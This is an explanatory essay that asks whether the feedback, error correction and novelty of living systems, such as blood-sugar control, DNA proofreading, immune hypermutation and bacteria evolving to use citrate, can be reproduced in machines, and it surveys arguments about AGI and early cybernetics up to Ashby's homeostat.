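# Can the Feedback and Error Correction of Living Systems Be Reproduced in Artificial Ones?

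## What is the question, and what would count as an answer?

A thermostat, a healing wound and a population of bacteria that becomes resistant to an antibiotic all correct errors, but in different ways. The thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the value on the dial, and switches the heating on or off. The heating changes the temperature, which the thermostat then measures again. This is *feedback*, an arrangement in which the result of an action becomes an input to the next action.

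When someone cuts a finger, blood clots, immune cells clear away debris, and skin cells at the edges of the cut divide and move across the gap until they meet cells from the other side. Healing also uses feedback, but no person set its target, and the body being repaired produces the cells that repair it. The thermostat and the wound are both examples of *error correction*, which is any process that detects a departure from some standard and reduces it.

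The bacteria fit that definition only loosely. A dose of the drug kills nearly all of them, but a few survive because a chance copying mistake in their DNA altered, for example, the protein the drug binds to. The survivors multiply, and the drug soon stops working. No cell noticed a problem or looked for a solution. The standard was survival, and the correction was the death of the cells that didn't meet it. Biologists call this *variation and selection*: altered copies arise and the ones that do better remain, though nothing has to predict which ones those will be. While a healed finger has roughly the skin it had before, the bacterial population gains a capacity it lacked. This is *novelty* in the simplest sense, a form or function that the system did not have before.

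Artificial systems can have feedback, as thermostats do. The dispute is over whether something people make could also maintain itself from its own resources and keep finding new forms by trial and error, as living things do. One argument concludes that nobody can program such a thing yet, and another that nobody ever will.

### The weak argument: nobody understands it well enough

The more modest argument runs as follows.

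1. Living systems create novelty by trying variants and removing errors.
2. Nobody understands in enough detail how they do it.
3. People can program only what they understand.
4. So nobody can yet program a machine to do it.

The question appears in nearly this form in Toni Muendel's *AGI Isn't Close* (2022), an essay on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site. Muendel wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropy tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that would inform or change its views on the future of AI. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Nick Beckstead (2022) put the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist at 20% by the start of 2043 and 60% by the start of 2100, and entrants had to shift these estimates. By AGI he meant, roughly, AI cheap and capable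 enough to replace human labour in any job. After FTX went bankrupt, Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably not be paid.

Muendel's essay was poorly received on the forum where it was posted. The site's index of entries, *Future Fund Worldview Prize* (2022), lists it with a score of −8 and 24 comments, and several readers complained that it asserted more than it argued. It is still useful because it states some premises that people often leave unspoken, and because its readers quickly found its weaknesses.

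The essay adopts the philosopher of science Karl Popper's view that knowledge grows when people guess at solutions and eliminate the errors in their guesses. It also adopts the physicist David Deutsch's broad notion of knowledge as information with causal power, so that genes hold knowledge too. Muendel therefore recognises two processes that create knowledge, the slow and mindless replication, variation and selection of genes and the much quicker conjecture and criticism of human minds. Muendel allows that today's computers may already be powerful enough to create knowledge, but says people don't know how to program them to do it. Nobody knows how lifeless chemistry became living, or how living things came to copy themselves, and Muendel holds that people must learn both before they can program the process.

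The gaps that Muendel lists concern the origin of life. Biologists can know a great deal about what happens after copying begins without knowing how it began, so premise 2 is much stronger for some parts of the process than for others.

The other difficulty is that premise 3 doesn't follow from the rule of thumb the essay cites to support it, Deutsch's "If you can't program it, you haven't understood it". The rule means that whoever understands a process can program it. Premise 3 is the converse, that whoever can program a process must understand it. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years without any theory of heredity, so people can bring about some things they don't understand. This doesn't settle whether programming is like that, and Deutsch has a fuller argument on that question.

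### The strong argument: no program could do it

The weak argument has a "yet" in its conclusion. The strong argument drops it.

1. A program is an algorithm, and an algorithm works only with symbols and rules that its makers have fixed beforehand, whether openly or by implication.
2. Living systems produce themselves, and evolution finds new functions, in ways that no such fixed set of symbols and rules can capture.
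3. So no program could do what living systems do, however well its makers understood them.

The main proponents of the strong argument are the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen and, more recently, Johannes Jaeger, who base it on the way organisms make themselves. Stuart Kauffman and Andrea Roli also defend it, on the grounds that evolution's new functions cannot be listed in advance. The argument's scope depends on what counts as an algorithm. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) defines an algorithm as a finite set of symbols encoding operations that a universal Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised general-purpose computer, can execute. Anything that can be obtained this way is *computable*. The strong argument therefore applies to every possible computer program, including programs that learn.

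The weak and strong arguments rest on opposed views of the world, so the strong one is not just a bolder version of the weak one. Muendel thinks AGI is certainly possible because, according to the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, a universal computer can simulate every physical process. Jaeger and colleagues explicitly reject this principle. Someone who accepts the weak argument on Muendel's grounds therefore cannot consistently accept the strong one.

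A single working program whose makers did not understand what it did would refute premise 3 of the weak argument. The strong argument is harder to test, because a long run of failures is equally consistent with success being impossible and with nobody having succeeded yet. Establishing it requires a proof that covers even methods nobody has invented.

That standard is hard to meet, as a related dispute over human intelligence shows. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that AI equal to human intelligence is mathematically impossible, because the brain is a complex dynamic system and nobody can model such a system in a form that runs on a computer. The book's second edition (2025) keeps the core argument unchanged. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they have shown only that such AI is impossible in practice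 with current mathematical techniques, not that it is logically impossible. If he is right, their argument does not support the "never" in their title. Some versions of the biological argument include a similar qualification. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, conclude that true AGI is out of reach "in the current algorithmic frame of AI research".

### What "reproduce" may mean

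People who disagree about whether a machine could reproduce what living things do are often asking for different things.

Some people ask only that an artificial system produce the same results as a living one, however it works inside. A program that worked out which mutations would make a bacterium resistant would meet this standard in a small way, as would one that found and repaired its own faults. The test is to give the system a task and see whether it succeeds. Experiments in which language models (neural networks trained on large amounts of text) correct their own mistakes, or propose new algorithms and designs, mainly test whether artificial systems can meet this standard.

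Others ask for the same kind of process, so the difference between simulation and instantiation matters. A simulation represents a process, while an instantiation is an actual case of it. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) repeat the philosopher John Searle's remark that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us all drenched. They think consciousness depends on metabolism and cannot come from computation alone. But simulating some processes also instantiates them. For example, a simulated calculation is itself a calculation, and its answer is as good as any other.

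If evolution by variation and selection means making altered copies and keeping those that do better, then a computer carries it out when it copies strings of code, alters some of them and deletes the worse ones. The strings are physical patterns in the computer's memory, and some of them really do disappear, so it would be odd to say that the selection was merely represented. Digestion is different, since a simulated bacterium that eats simulated sugar gets no energy from it. Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can approximate physical and cognitive processes, but deny that this makes those processes a form of computation.

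Other scientists see computation in life itself. Delvigne, Fedorec and Garza (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, call it "a defining feature of living systems". They define computation as any transformation of inputs and internal states into functional outputs, a far broader definition than Turing's, and classify organisms as a distinct kind of analog computer. One could accept all of this and still doubt that a digital program could do the same work.

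Evolution in software is the obvious test of whether the same process can run in a machine, and the result depends on whether new adaptive forms keep appearing or eventually stop. Kauffman and Roli's arguments give a reason to expect that they must stop under any fixed set of rules. It would be too much, though, to require a computer to replay the history of life on Earth down to each quantum event, including those that could have occurred but did not. Kauffman's *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind* (2009) denies that a computer could ever do this. That may well be true, but it leaves open whether a computer could host a different evolution with its own history.

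The most demanding standard is that an artificial system must maintain itself. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word *autopoiesis* for this. *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) summarizes their view of a living system as a network of production processes that continuously regenerates the components on which the network depends. A cell makes its own membrane and enzymes, but a program does not make its processor or power supply. Excellent results, or even endless novelty in software, would therefore not meet this standard.

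*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) argues that an organism's goals come from its need to keep making itself. It dies if it stops, so some things are good or bad for it, whereas an algorithm gets its goals from outside. Jaeger concludes that algorithms can imitate agency but never truly reproduce it. He does not rule out all artificial agents, however, and predicts that if anyone ever creates AGI, it will come out of a biological laboratory. The relevant evidence is therefore the attempt to build self-maintaining cells from chemical parts. Success there would not refute his argument about algorithms, because a synthetic cell is artificial but is not a program.

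Someone who starts from the living cell can still be optimistic about AGI. Yuri Barzov's *The missing link to AGI* (2022), written for the same contest as Muendel's essay, also holds that AI research must begin with bacteria and cells. Barzov thought AGI would very likely emerge within a decade, probably from something like xenobots, tiny synthetic creatures that researchers make from frog cells.

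### What "program" may mean

Premise 3 of the weak argument, that people can program only what they understand, depends on a second ambiguous word, "program". It can mean writing out each step, as the designer of a digital thermostat does. In this sense the premise is close to a truism, since nobody can write down steps they do not know. But "program" can also mean setting up a process that finds the steps.

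Readers of Muendel's essay saw this at once. One objected that machine learning is a trial-and-error procedure and "not just a set of commands". Another brought up AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its designers supplied the rules of the game and a method of learning. The program developed its skill through training, so nobody had to understand that skill first and write it into the program.

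Muendel answered that AlphaZero had created no knowledge. It had found efficiencies in a finite game whose rules people had invented, and people had to make new knowledge out of what it found. Muendel conceded more when the discussion turned to evolution. Genes create knowledge by replicating with variations and dying. On whether a computer program could do the same faster, Muendel wrote, "I think it can", but only in a simulated environment that people had made, and people do not know the natural world well enough to simulate it accurately.

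This concedes that the process can be programmed. The original objection was that nobody understood the process, whereas the new one is that people don't understand the world in which it would have to run. There may be a way around this, because a program that directs laboratory experiments can test its guesses against nature instead of a simulation. But when a reader cited a machine that searched through chemical combinations by trial and error, Muendel replied that people had devised the ranking by which the machine judged them.

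After these exchanges, the weak argument is reduced to a claim about the *evaluator*, the test or score that determines which variants an artificial system keeps. Bacteria need no one to write their evaluator, whereas AlphaZero's designers specified what counts as winning. Muendel suggests that a sign of AGI would be a chess program that writes its own rules and steps outside its game. Self-regulating machines, evolved software and language models that revise their own work therefore all bear on premise 3, and for each we have to ask whether its makers set the steps, only the test, or neither.

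## How do living things correct errors and still produce something new?

A body keeps its blood sugar near a target value, and a cell that copies its DNA can check the new strand against the old one. Selection removes many of the harmful mutations that arise in a population of bacteria, even though the population has no target value or master copy. Engineers can build a target or a master copy into a machine, but neither helps much in finding something new, because nobody has the value or the copy beforehand.

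### Keeping blood sugar steady

*Homeostasis* is the maintenance of a steady internal state. In a healthy person who hasn't eaten for several hours, a litre of blood plasma holds about 5 millimoles of glucose, a little under a gram. A meal raises the level, and the body brings it back down in four steps.

1. Glucose passes from the blood into the beta cells of the pancreas, so that the level inside these cells follows the level outside. This is the sensor.
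2. Inside the cell, an enzyme called glucokinase starts to break the glucose down. It works slowly at 5 millimoles per litre and a good deal faster above that. The faster it works, the more ATP the cell makes (ATP is the molecule that cells use as fuel).
3. The extra ATP closes potassium channels in the cell's membrane. The voltage across the membrane changes, calcium flows in, and the cell releases the hormone insulin. This is the response.
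4. Insulin causes muscle and fat cells to take up glucose and the liver to release less of it. Blood sugar falls, the beta cells make less ATP, and they release less insulin.

If blood sugar falls too far, other cells in the pancreas release a second hormone, glucagon, which makes the liver release stored glucose.

The blood sugar level at which a beta cell releases more insulin depends mostly on how tightly the enzyme glucokinase binds glucose, not on an adjustable setting like a thermostat's. People who inherit one faulty copy of the glucokinase gene still keep their blood sugar steady, but at a higher level. The feedback loop can correct blood sugar but not a mistake in the gene, so the body also depends on accurate copying of DNA.

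### Copying DNA

DNA consists of two strands, each a chain of four kinds of chemical units called bases. The bases pair in a fixed way, A with T and C with G, so each strand determines the other. Before a cell divides, it separates the strands, and enzymes called polymerases build a new partner strand along each one. Three stages make this copying accurate.

The first is base selection. Unlike a correct base, a wrong one usually doesn't fit the working part of the polymerase, so the polymerase adds a wrong base only about once in 100,000 times. Even at this rate, a human cell would make more than 100,000 mistakes whenever it divides, because it has to place 12.8 billion bases, according to the estimates in *Selective Inhibition of DNA Polymerase Proofreading*.

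During proofreading, the next stage, a wrong base at the end of the growing strand fits poorly and slows the polymerase down. The loose end tends to slip into another site on the same enzyme, which cuts off the last base, and the polymerase then fills the position again. About 1,280 mistakes get past this stage, or one in ten million bases. That estimate assumes a typical hundredfold reduction in errors. *Fidelity of DNA replication* gives a range of 10-fold to 1,000-fold.

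In mismatch repair, other proteins bind where the two strands don't pair and cut out a stretch of the new strand, and a polymerase fills the gap. This improves accuracy roughly another thousandfold, leaving about one mistake per genome, or one in ten billion bases.

Mismatch repair, unlike proofreading, needs a way to identify which strand is wrong, because a mismatch shows only that the two strands disagree. In the gut bacterium *E. coli*, the old strand carries chemical tags that the cell adds to the new strand only some minutes later, and the repair proteins cut the strand without tags. If they cut either strand at random, half of their repairs would make the mistake permanent.

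Biologists can measure what each stage contributes by disabling it. Weakening any one of the three stages raises mutation rates 10-fold to 100-fold, according to *DNA Polymerases at the Eukaryotic Replication Fork Thirty Years after*. In yeast whose main proofreading polymerase could no longer proofread, deleting a mismatch-repair gene raised the mutation rate another 157-fold on average. *Mutator Suppression and Escape from Replication Error–Induced Extinction in Yeast* concludes that mismatch repair had been fixing more than 99% of that polymerase's mistakes. The stages also make up for each other's weaknesses. Proofreading is worse at removing mismatches in which the wrong base is similar in shape to the right one, and mismatch repair is better at removing them.

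None of this machinery responds to what a gene does, so once a harmful mutation is in both strands of the DNA, the cell copies it as accurately as any other sequence.

### How a second check can square the error rate

Cells make about one error per billion bases when they copy DNA. If they relied only on the difference in how tightly right and wrong bases bind, they would make one in every 10,000 to 100,000, according to *Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics in Biochemical Systems and Its Application*. The problem is worse in protein synthesis, where the ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine, has to tell apart carrier molecules that differ by only one or two weak bonds. *Many will enter, few will win* puts the error rate from binding alone at above 5% for each unit of the protein. At 5%, a chain of 300 units would come out perfect about twice in ten million attempts. For half of the chains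 to be perfect, the error rate would have to be near 0.2%.

The physicist John Hopfield found a way round this and worked it out for protein synthesis and DNA copying in *Kinetic Proofreading* (1974). The biologist Jacques Ninio reached the same idea independently and published it in 1975.

Suppose an enzyme meets right and wrong molecules equally often. Each molecule binds, then either falls off or goes on to the next step. Both kinds go on at the same rate, w. The right molecule falls off at rate r, while the wrong one binds more weakly and falls off at the faster rate r/f, where f is less than 1. If their binding energies differ by Δ, in units of thermal energy, then f = e^(−Δ), so a difference of 4.6 units gives an f of 0.01.

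If molecules usually fall off before they go on, about w/r of the right molecules and about wf/r of the wrong ones go on. Dividing the second share by the first gives an error rate of about f. Slowing the enzyme brings the error rate closer to f but never below it.

If the molecules that go on enter a second bound state, where they can fall off again at the same rates before the enzyme finishes the product, each share is squared. About (w/r)² of the right molecules and (wf/r)² of the wrong ones reach the end, so the error rate is f².

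Suppose f is 0.01 and a right molecule falls off nine times for every time it continues to the next step. One right molecule in 10 then passes the first check. A wrong molecule falls off 900 times for every time it continues, so one in 901 passes, and the error rate after one check is about 1 in 90. One right molecule in 100 and one wrong molecule in about 812,000 pass both checks, so the error rate drops to about 1 in 8,100, close to the predicted f² of 1 in 10,000.

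The scheme fails if molecules can enter the later state directly, because wrong molecules would then skip the first check. At equilibrium, molecules move both ways along every path, and the ratio of wrong to right molecules in any state depends only on the binding energies, so it remains f however many states are added. The cell therefore needs a one-way step between the checks, and it uses energy to drive that step, for example by splitting a phosphate group off ATP. The fuel acts the same way on right and wrong molecules.

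Accuracy takes time and energy. In the example, 100 right molecules bind for every one that ends up in a product. Ten of those 100 use fuel, and the enzyme then loses nine of the ten. Biologists usually describe this as a trade-off among speed, accuracy and energy. *Nonequilibrium Theory for Molecular Machine Design* argues that the trade-off holds only at the limits of what a system can do, and that real proofreading networks have evolved close to the optimum.

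In kinetic proofreading, the later check uses the same small difference as the earlier one, so it has no better information. Repeating the check can still make a system more accurate than its best single test, without anyone supplying the right answer. Similarly, John von Neumann showed that a reliable machine can be built from unreliable parts. *Kinetic Proofreading Can Enhance Specificity in a Nonenzymatic DNA Strand Displacement Network* describes an engineered version of proofreading that works outside living cells, using DNA strands and no enzymes.

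### How much error selection can bear

Under natural selection, a mutation counts as an error only if its carriers leave fewer descendants than their rivals in their current environment, not because it differs from the old DNA strand. If its carriers leave more, the mutation becomes the norm. The same process therefore preserves what works and replaces it when something better appears.

There is a limit to this. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen asked how much copying error a population could stand before selection lost its hold. Take a sequence of L letters, with a chance u of a mistake at each letter in each round of copying. The chance that a whole copy comes out perfect is (1 − u)^L, which is close to e^(−uL) when u is small. Suppose the best sequence makes s times as many copies as its rivals. It can keep its place only if its perfect copies still outnumber theirs, which means that s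 × e^(−uL) must be greater than 1. Taking logarithms gives the greatest length that selection can maintain:

L ≈ ln(s) / u

If the best sequence copies itself twice as fast as the rest (s = 2), ln(s) is about 0.69. Selection can then maintain only about 69 letters with one mistake per 100 letters, but about 690 million with one mistake per billion. The size of the advantage matters much less. Raising s from 2 to 100 increases the maximum length less than sevenfold, because the limit depends only on the logarithm of s. Beyond this limit, which biologists call the *error threshold*, the best sequence still copies itself fastest, but its copies mutate faster than selection can replace them.

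The threshold creates a puzzle about the origin of life. Molecules that copied themselves without enzymes would have made many mistakes. If they miscopied around one letter in 100, they could not have been much longer than 100 letters, which is too short to encode an enzyme that copies accurately. Encoding that enzyme would take a longer sequence, which could not be maintained without accurate copying. This is a more precise version of one of Muendel's complaints, that nobody knows how living things came to copy themselves.

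Modern microbes stay well inside the limit. When ln(s) is near 1, Eigen's formula allows about one error per genome copied. *Fidelity in Archaeal Information Processing* reports that bacteria, fungi and the viruses that infect bacteria make only 0.003 to 0.004 errors per genome copied, a regularity known as Drake's rule. For the 4.6 million base pairs of *E. coli*, this is less than one error per billion letters. Human cells make about one error per genome in every division, which would put them near the limit if every letter mattered. But large parts of the human genome can change with little or no effect. Eigen's simple model assumes that any change to the best sequence does harm, so L should include only the letters that matter.

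Yeast cells that lose both the proofreading of one main polymerase and an important part of mismatch repair die out within a few generations, unless a further mutation makes copying more accurate again. They probably die because mutations break essential genes, which is a more direct route to extinction than the slow loss of the best sequence in Eigen's model. In both cases, mutations arrive faster than selection can remove them.

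A population that never made a copying mistake would also die out eventually, because it could not adapt to changes such as a new antibiotic. But selection cannot act on benefits that haven't arrived yet, so this future need doesn't explain why cells still make errors. A simpler explanation is that greater accuracy takes energy and time, and at some point further improvement isn't worth it. Some heat-loving microbes have error rates five times lower than Drake's rule predicts, which suggests that the balance between accuracy and speed or energy use depends on how an organism lives.

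### Why the instructions have to be digital

Eigen assumes in his formula that sequences consist of separate letters. The physicist Chiara Marletto argues that accurate self-reproduction is impossible without them. In *Constructor Theory of Life* (2014), she responds to a claim by the earlier physicists Eugene Wigner and David Bohm that organisms could copy themselves accurately only if the laws of physics were tailored for the purpose. She asks whether organisms could do so under *no-design laws*, which don't already contain the design of any organism. Under such laws, simple materials left to themselves can do a few simple things, none very accurately, and never produce a bacterium or a car factory outright.

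Her method, *constructor theory*, which she shares with David Deutsch, describes physics in terms of which transformations are possible and which are not. A *constructor* is anything that can cause a transformation and then do so again, as a catalyst or a robot can, at least approximately.

1. Take a factory that builds cars. Since no law of nature contains the design of a car, the factory must break the job into smaller steps, and those into smaller ones, until it reaches steps that happen by themselves, such as metal oxidising in air.
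2. The machines that carry out these steps could just as well build other things. What makes them build a car is a recipe that specifies which steps to take and when.
3. Machines wear out, so something must replace both them and the recipe. The factory can rebuild the machines by following instructions, but if the recipe also needed a recipe, there would be no end to it. The only way out is to copy the recipe blindly, piece by piece.
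4. Blind copying makes mistakes, and high accuracy requires correcting them. This is possible only if the pieces have separate allowed values with forbidden values in between.

Marletto claims that correcting errors in a continuum is logically impossible, not just hard. If people pass on the length of a stick by cutting each new stick to match the last one, every copy will be a little off. When any length is allowed, nothing about a stick shows that it is wrong, so the errors pile up. If the only allowed lengths are one metre and two metres, a stick of 1.03 metres is obviously a bad copy of one metre, and the next person can correct it.

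Applied to organisms, the argument implies that an accurate self-reproducer must consist of a digital recipe and a *vehicle*, which is everything else, a division von Neumann had already found. The vehicle copies the recipe and then builds a new vehicle from it. In bacteria, the recipe is the DNA, and the vehicle includes the copying enzymes and the ribosomes. Building errors don't accumulate because the offspring's vehicle is built from the recipe rather than copied from the parent's worn vehicle. A machine that scanned a bacterium in three dimensions and printed another would lack this protection because, without a recipe, it couldn't distinguish a fault in the original from a feature.

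So the only special thing physics must provide is the possibility of digital information, along with enough time and energy. The argument does not mention carbon or cells. Marletto remarks that an accurate self-reproducer could go on existing if a chemical laboratory had made it. Computers already store and copy digital recipes extremely well, but they lack a vehicle that can rebuild itself.

Marletto's result applies to only part of the dispute about machines. If it is right, Wigner and Bohm were wrong to think that physics is an obstacle to self-reproduction. But the strong argument is about algorithms, not physics, and a proof that self-reproducers are possible "given enough knowledge" doesn't show where the knowledge would come from or whether a program alone could use it. The proof also covers only highly accurate self-reproduction. Crude copiers such as short strands of RNA, a chemical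 relative of DNA, can arise without design, and Marletto thinks they are enough to start natural selection.

### Controlled error in the immune system

The human body uses variation and selection within a single lifetime to make antibodies, the proteins that bind to viruses, bacteria and other foreign matter. During an infection, some B cells, the cells that make antibodies, gather in temporary structures called germinal centres in the lymph nodes and spleen. *The germinal center antibody response in health and disease* (DeFranco, 2016) describes how B cells there go through repeated cycles of mutation, multiplication and selection for antibodies that bind more tightly.

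An enzyme called AID starts the mutations in antibody genes by changing the base C into U, which doesn't belong in DNA. The cell's repair enzymes remove the U but make errors that add further variation, according to *Higher Incidence of B Cell Malignancies in Primary Immunodeficiencies*.

The resulting mutation rate is about one per 1,000 bases in each cell generation, roughly a million times the rate in ordinary DNA copying. It applies to the stretch of about 700 bases that determines what the antibody binds to. Most of the changes are useless or harmful, but a few greatly improve binding. *Co-Stimulation of BCR and Toll-Like Receptor 7 Increases Somatic Hypermutation* notes that exchanging a single amino acid in one well-studied mouse antibody makes it bind ten times as strongly. B cells that bind well get more help from other immune cells, called T cells, and divide more, so antibodies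 improve without any part of the body holding a description of the right one.

At one error per 1,000 letters, Eigen's formula allows a sequence with a twofold advantage to be up to about 690 letters long, which is almost exactly the length of the mutating stretch. The match is probably a coincidence, since many of those letters can change harmlessly, but it shows that the process runs close to that limit. The descendants of one successful B cell can take over a germinal centre of 2,000 cells within days, dividing several times in a row with no selection in between. If they mutated at the normal rate throughout, they would ruin the antibody that made them successful.

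Pae, Schwan and colleagues (2025), in *Transient silencing of hypermutation preserves B cell affinity during clonal bursting*, found that B cells temporarily stop mutating their antibody genes while they multiply rapidly. The researchers immunised mice, chose 12 germinal centres that had each been taken over by a single family of cells, and sequenced one of the antibody genes. At the normal mutation rate, about 18 of 1,024 cells, or less than 2%, should still have the founder's sequence after ten divisions, but on average 32% did. The team then simulated the growth of each germinal centre 10,000 times at a constant mutation rate. Only 21 of the 120,000 runs kept as many unchanged cells as the germinal centre being simulated.

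In a further experiment, Pae and colleagues gave mice a treatment that forced certain B cells into a rapid burst of division. The mutation rate fell from 0.95 to 0.17 per 1,000 bases for each daughter cell. Mutation stopped for the first 48 hours, then returned almost to normal. The cells still had the gene for AID, the enzyme that starts these mutations, switched on. But mutation happens during a short resting phase early in the cell's cycle, and cells that divide in quick succession skip this phase. They propose that most of these cells mutate only after their last division, just before selection begins again.

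The immune system limits error by confining the high mutation rate to a short stretch of DNA, while the usual error-correction machinery protects the rest. It also limits error by making most of the changes shortly before selection tests them.

### Bacteria that came to eat citrate

B cells improve an ability that antibodies already have. The best-documented case of a new ability comes from an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988. He started 12 populations of *E. coli* from a single strain, identical except for a harmless genetic marker. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh liquid, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold over six to seven generations. Every 500 generations, they freeze a sample of each population. The frozen bacteria stay alive, so researchers can revive an ancestor and compare it with its descendants, or let it evolve again.

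The liquid holds a little glucose, which limits growth, and over ten times as much citrate. *E. coli* cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present, because it doesn't take citrate into the cell, and microbiologists have long used this inability to identify the species. The citrate was there by accident. The recipe dates from work on penicillin around 1950, and nobody had bothered to reduce the amount (Blount, 2011, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*).

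For more than 30,000 generations, no population used citrate. In January 2003, one flask turned much cloudier than the others. Foreign bacteria had caused this before, so the team discarded the population and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks the flask was cloudy again. DNA tests showed that the bacteria growing on citrate carried mutations found only in that population's earlier generations. The team searched the frozen samples and traced the first citrate users to generation 31,500.

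*E. coli* already had a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene was off when oxygen was present. The decisive mutation copied a piece of DNA and placed the copy beside the original. This put one copy of the gene next to a switch that works with oxygen, which gave an existing gene a new use. The first citrate users could take in only a small fraction of the citrate. Later mutations, including one that let cells recover a substance they had to give up in exchange for citrate, made the ability much stronger, and the population grew several-fold.

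In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) considered two explanations for why the bacteria took so long to evolve the ability to use citrate. The mutation might be extremely rare, and equally rare whatever the starting point. Or it might depend on earlier mutations, in which case bacteria from later in the population's history should evolve the ability more easily. They tested this by reviving frozen bacteria from different times and letting them evolve again. No citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 bacteria of the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later generations produced citrate users significantly more often, though still rarely. The team concluded that, by generation 20,000, some mutation had made the ability to use citrate more likely to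 evolve.

Later work complicates that account. In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) inserted the switched-on citrate gene into bacteria from many points in the population's history and measured how well they competed. The mutation gave an advantage of only about 2% when it first arose. It seems to have given the original ancestor an advantage of about 1%, though that is close to the smallest difference the method can detect. It was harmful in 11 of 23 strains from between those two points, and in five of those it reduced competitive fitness by more than 20%.

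Leon and colleagues infer that early citrate users would have lost out to bacteria with mutations that made much better use of glucose. Some of those mutations then made citrate use harmful for a long time. The new ability could spread only after further mutations had undone the harm and competition for glucose had eased. If so, selection for immediate gains delayed a larger gain for thousands of generations.

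Scott Minnich and Carolyn Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, question the impression that the evolution of citrate use depends so much on history. They belong to a group that obtained citrate-using *E. coli* within weeks by growing the bacteria under conditions that directly favoured citrate use. Their experiment shows that *E. coli* can evolve the ability fairly easily under the right conditions. It doesn't contradict the replays, which used flasks where the bacteria could, for a while, always gain more by competing over glucose. How soon something new appears depends on which traits selection favours along the way, as well as on which mutations are possible.

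Producing something new also depends less on the number of mutations than one might think. By 2008, four of the 12 populations had lost part of their DNA repair and were mutating much faster than the others, but the population that evolved the ability to use citrate was not one of them.

The new ability changed the bacteria's environment. Citrate users released other carbon compounds that bacteria without the ability could eat, and the two kinds lived side by side for more than 10,000 generations before the non-users died out (Turner, Blount and Lenski, 2015, *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*). The citrate users did not become especially good at growing on citrate. When researchers grew them for another 2,500 generations, some on citrate alone, they adapted quickly at first, but many cells still died and some populations seemed to become less fit. *Genomic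 and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* attributes these problems to a persistent mismatch between the bacterium's physiology and its new food.

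## How can a machine correct itself without being told the correction?

The designer of a thermostat decides what counts as an error and what to do about it. Selection works without such instructions, as when Lenski's bacteria evolved to eat citrate. In the 1940s and 1950s, a group of mathematicians, engineers and physiologists asked how far a machine could correct itself without them. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) named their field after the Greek word for steersman and described it as the study of "control and communication in the animal and the machine".

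### Purpose as feedback

The field was founded partly on the claim that a machine can have a purpose. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) argued that purposeful behaviour depends on *negative feedback*, in which a system uses the gap between its present state and its goal to control its next action, and so narrows the gap. A torpedo that steers itself towards a ship has a purpose in this sense, but a clock doesn't, whatever its maker intended, because its hands move towards no final state. The idea grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. That project was not a success, according to Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*.

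To show how alike machines and animals are, Rosenblueth and colleagues described a failure they share. A machine that follows a moving light may turn too far, receive a stronger signal from the other side, and turn back even further, until its swings grow so large that it misses the light. People with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, have a similar problem. Their hands are steady at rest, but when they lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth and spills the water. The resemblance suggests, but doesn't prove, that the nervous system uses feedback to guide movement.

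With this kind of feedback, the designer still has to specify the correction. An autopilot keeps an aircraft level only if someone has connected it correctly to the ailerons (the hinged flaps that roll the aircraft). If the connection is reversed, the autopilot makes every roll worse and keeps doing so. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wanted a machine that could recover from that mistake.

### The homeostat

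Ashby completed his machine, the *homeostat*, in 1948. It had four identical units, each with a magnet on a pivot, and its task was to keep all four magnets near the centre. The magnets' positions stood for what Ashby called *essential variables*. *Homeostasis as a foundation for adaptive and emotional artificial intelligence* (Sarosiek, 2024) compares these to body temperature and blood pressure. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) explains how the machine worked.

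1. Each unit sends a current to the other three. The further its magnet has swung from the centre, the stronger the current.
2. The currents that reach a unit push its magnet one way or the other. The settings of each connection fix the direction and strength of the push.
3. With some combinations of settings, the magnets return to the centre after a disturbance. With others, they swing further and further away.
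4. When a magnet has swung about 45 degrees, it triggers a rotary switch in its unit. The switch moves to the next of 25 positions, each of which gives the unit different settings. Ashby took these values from a table of random numbers.
5. While the magnet stays beyond the limit, the switch moves again every two or three seconds. Once all the magnets stay within their limits, the switches stop and the settings remain as they are.

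Four switches with 25 positions each give 390,625 (25⁴) combinations. Ashby had not worked out which combinations were stable, and the machine stored no list of the stable ones.

In one test, Ashby ran a single unit and reversed a connection by hand. The magnet swung past its limit, and the first new setting brought it back. He reversed the connection again, and three settings failed before the fourth worked. In another test, he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together, which he had not thought of when he built the machine. The magnets became unstable, the switches moved, and the machine settled into a new stable arrangement. When he removed the fibre, the magnets became unstable again, so the new settings had worked only with the fibre in place.

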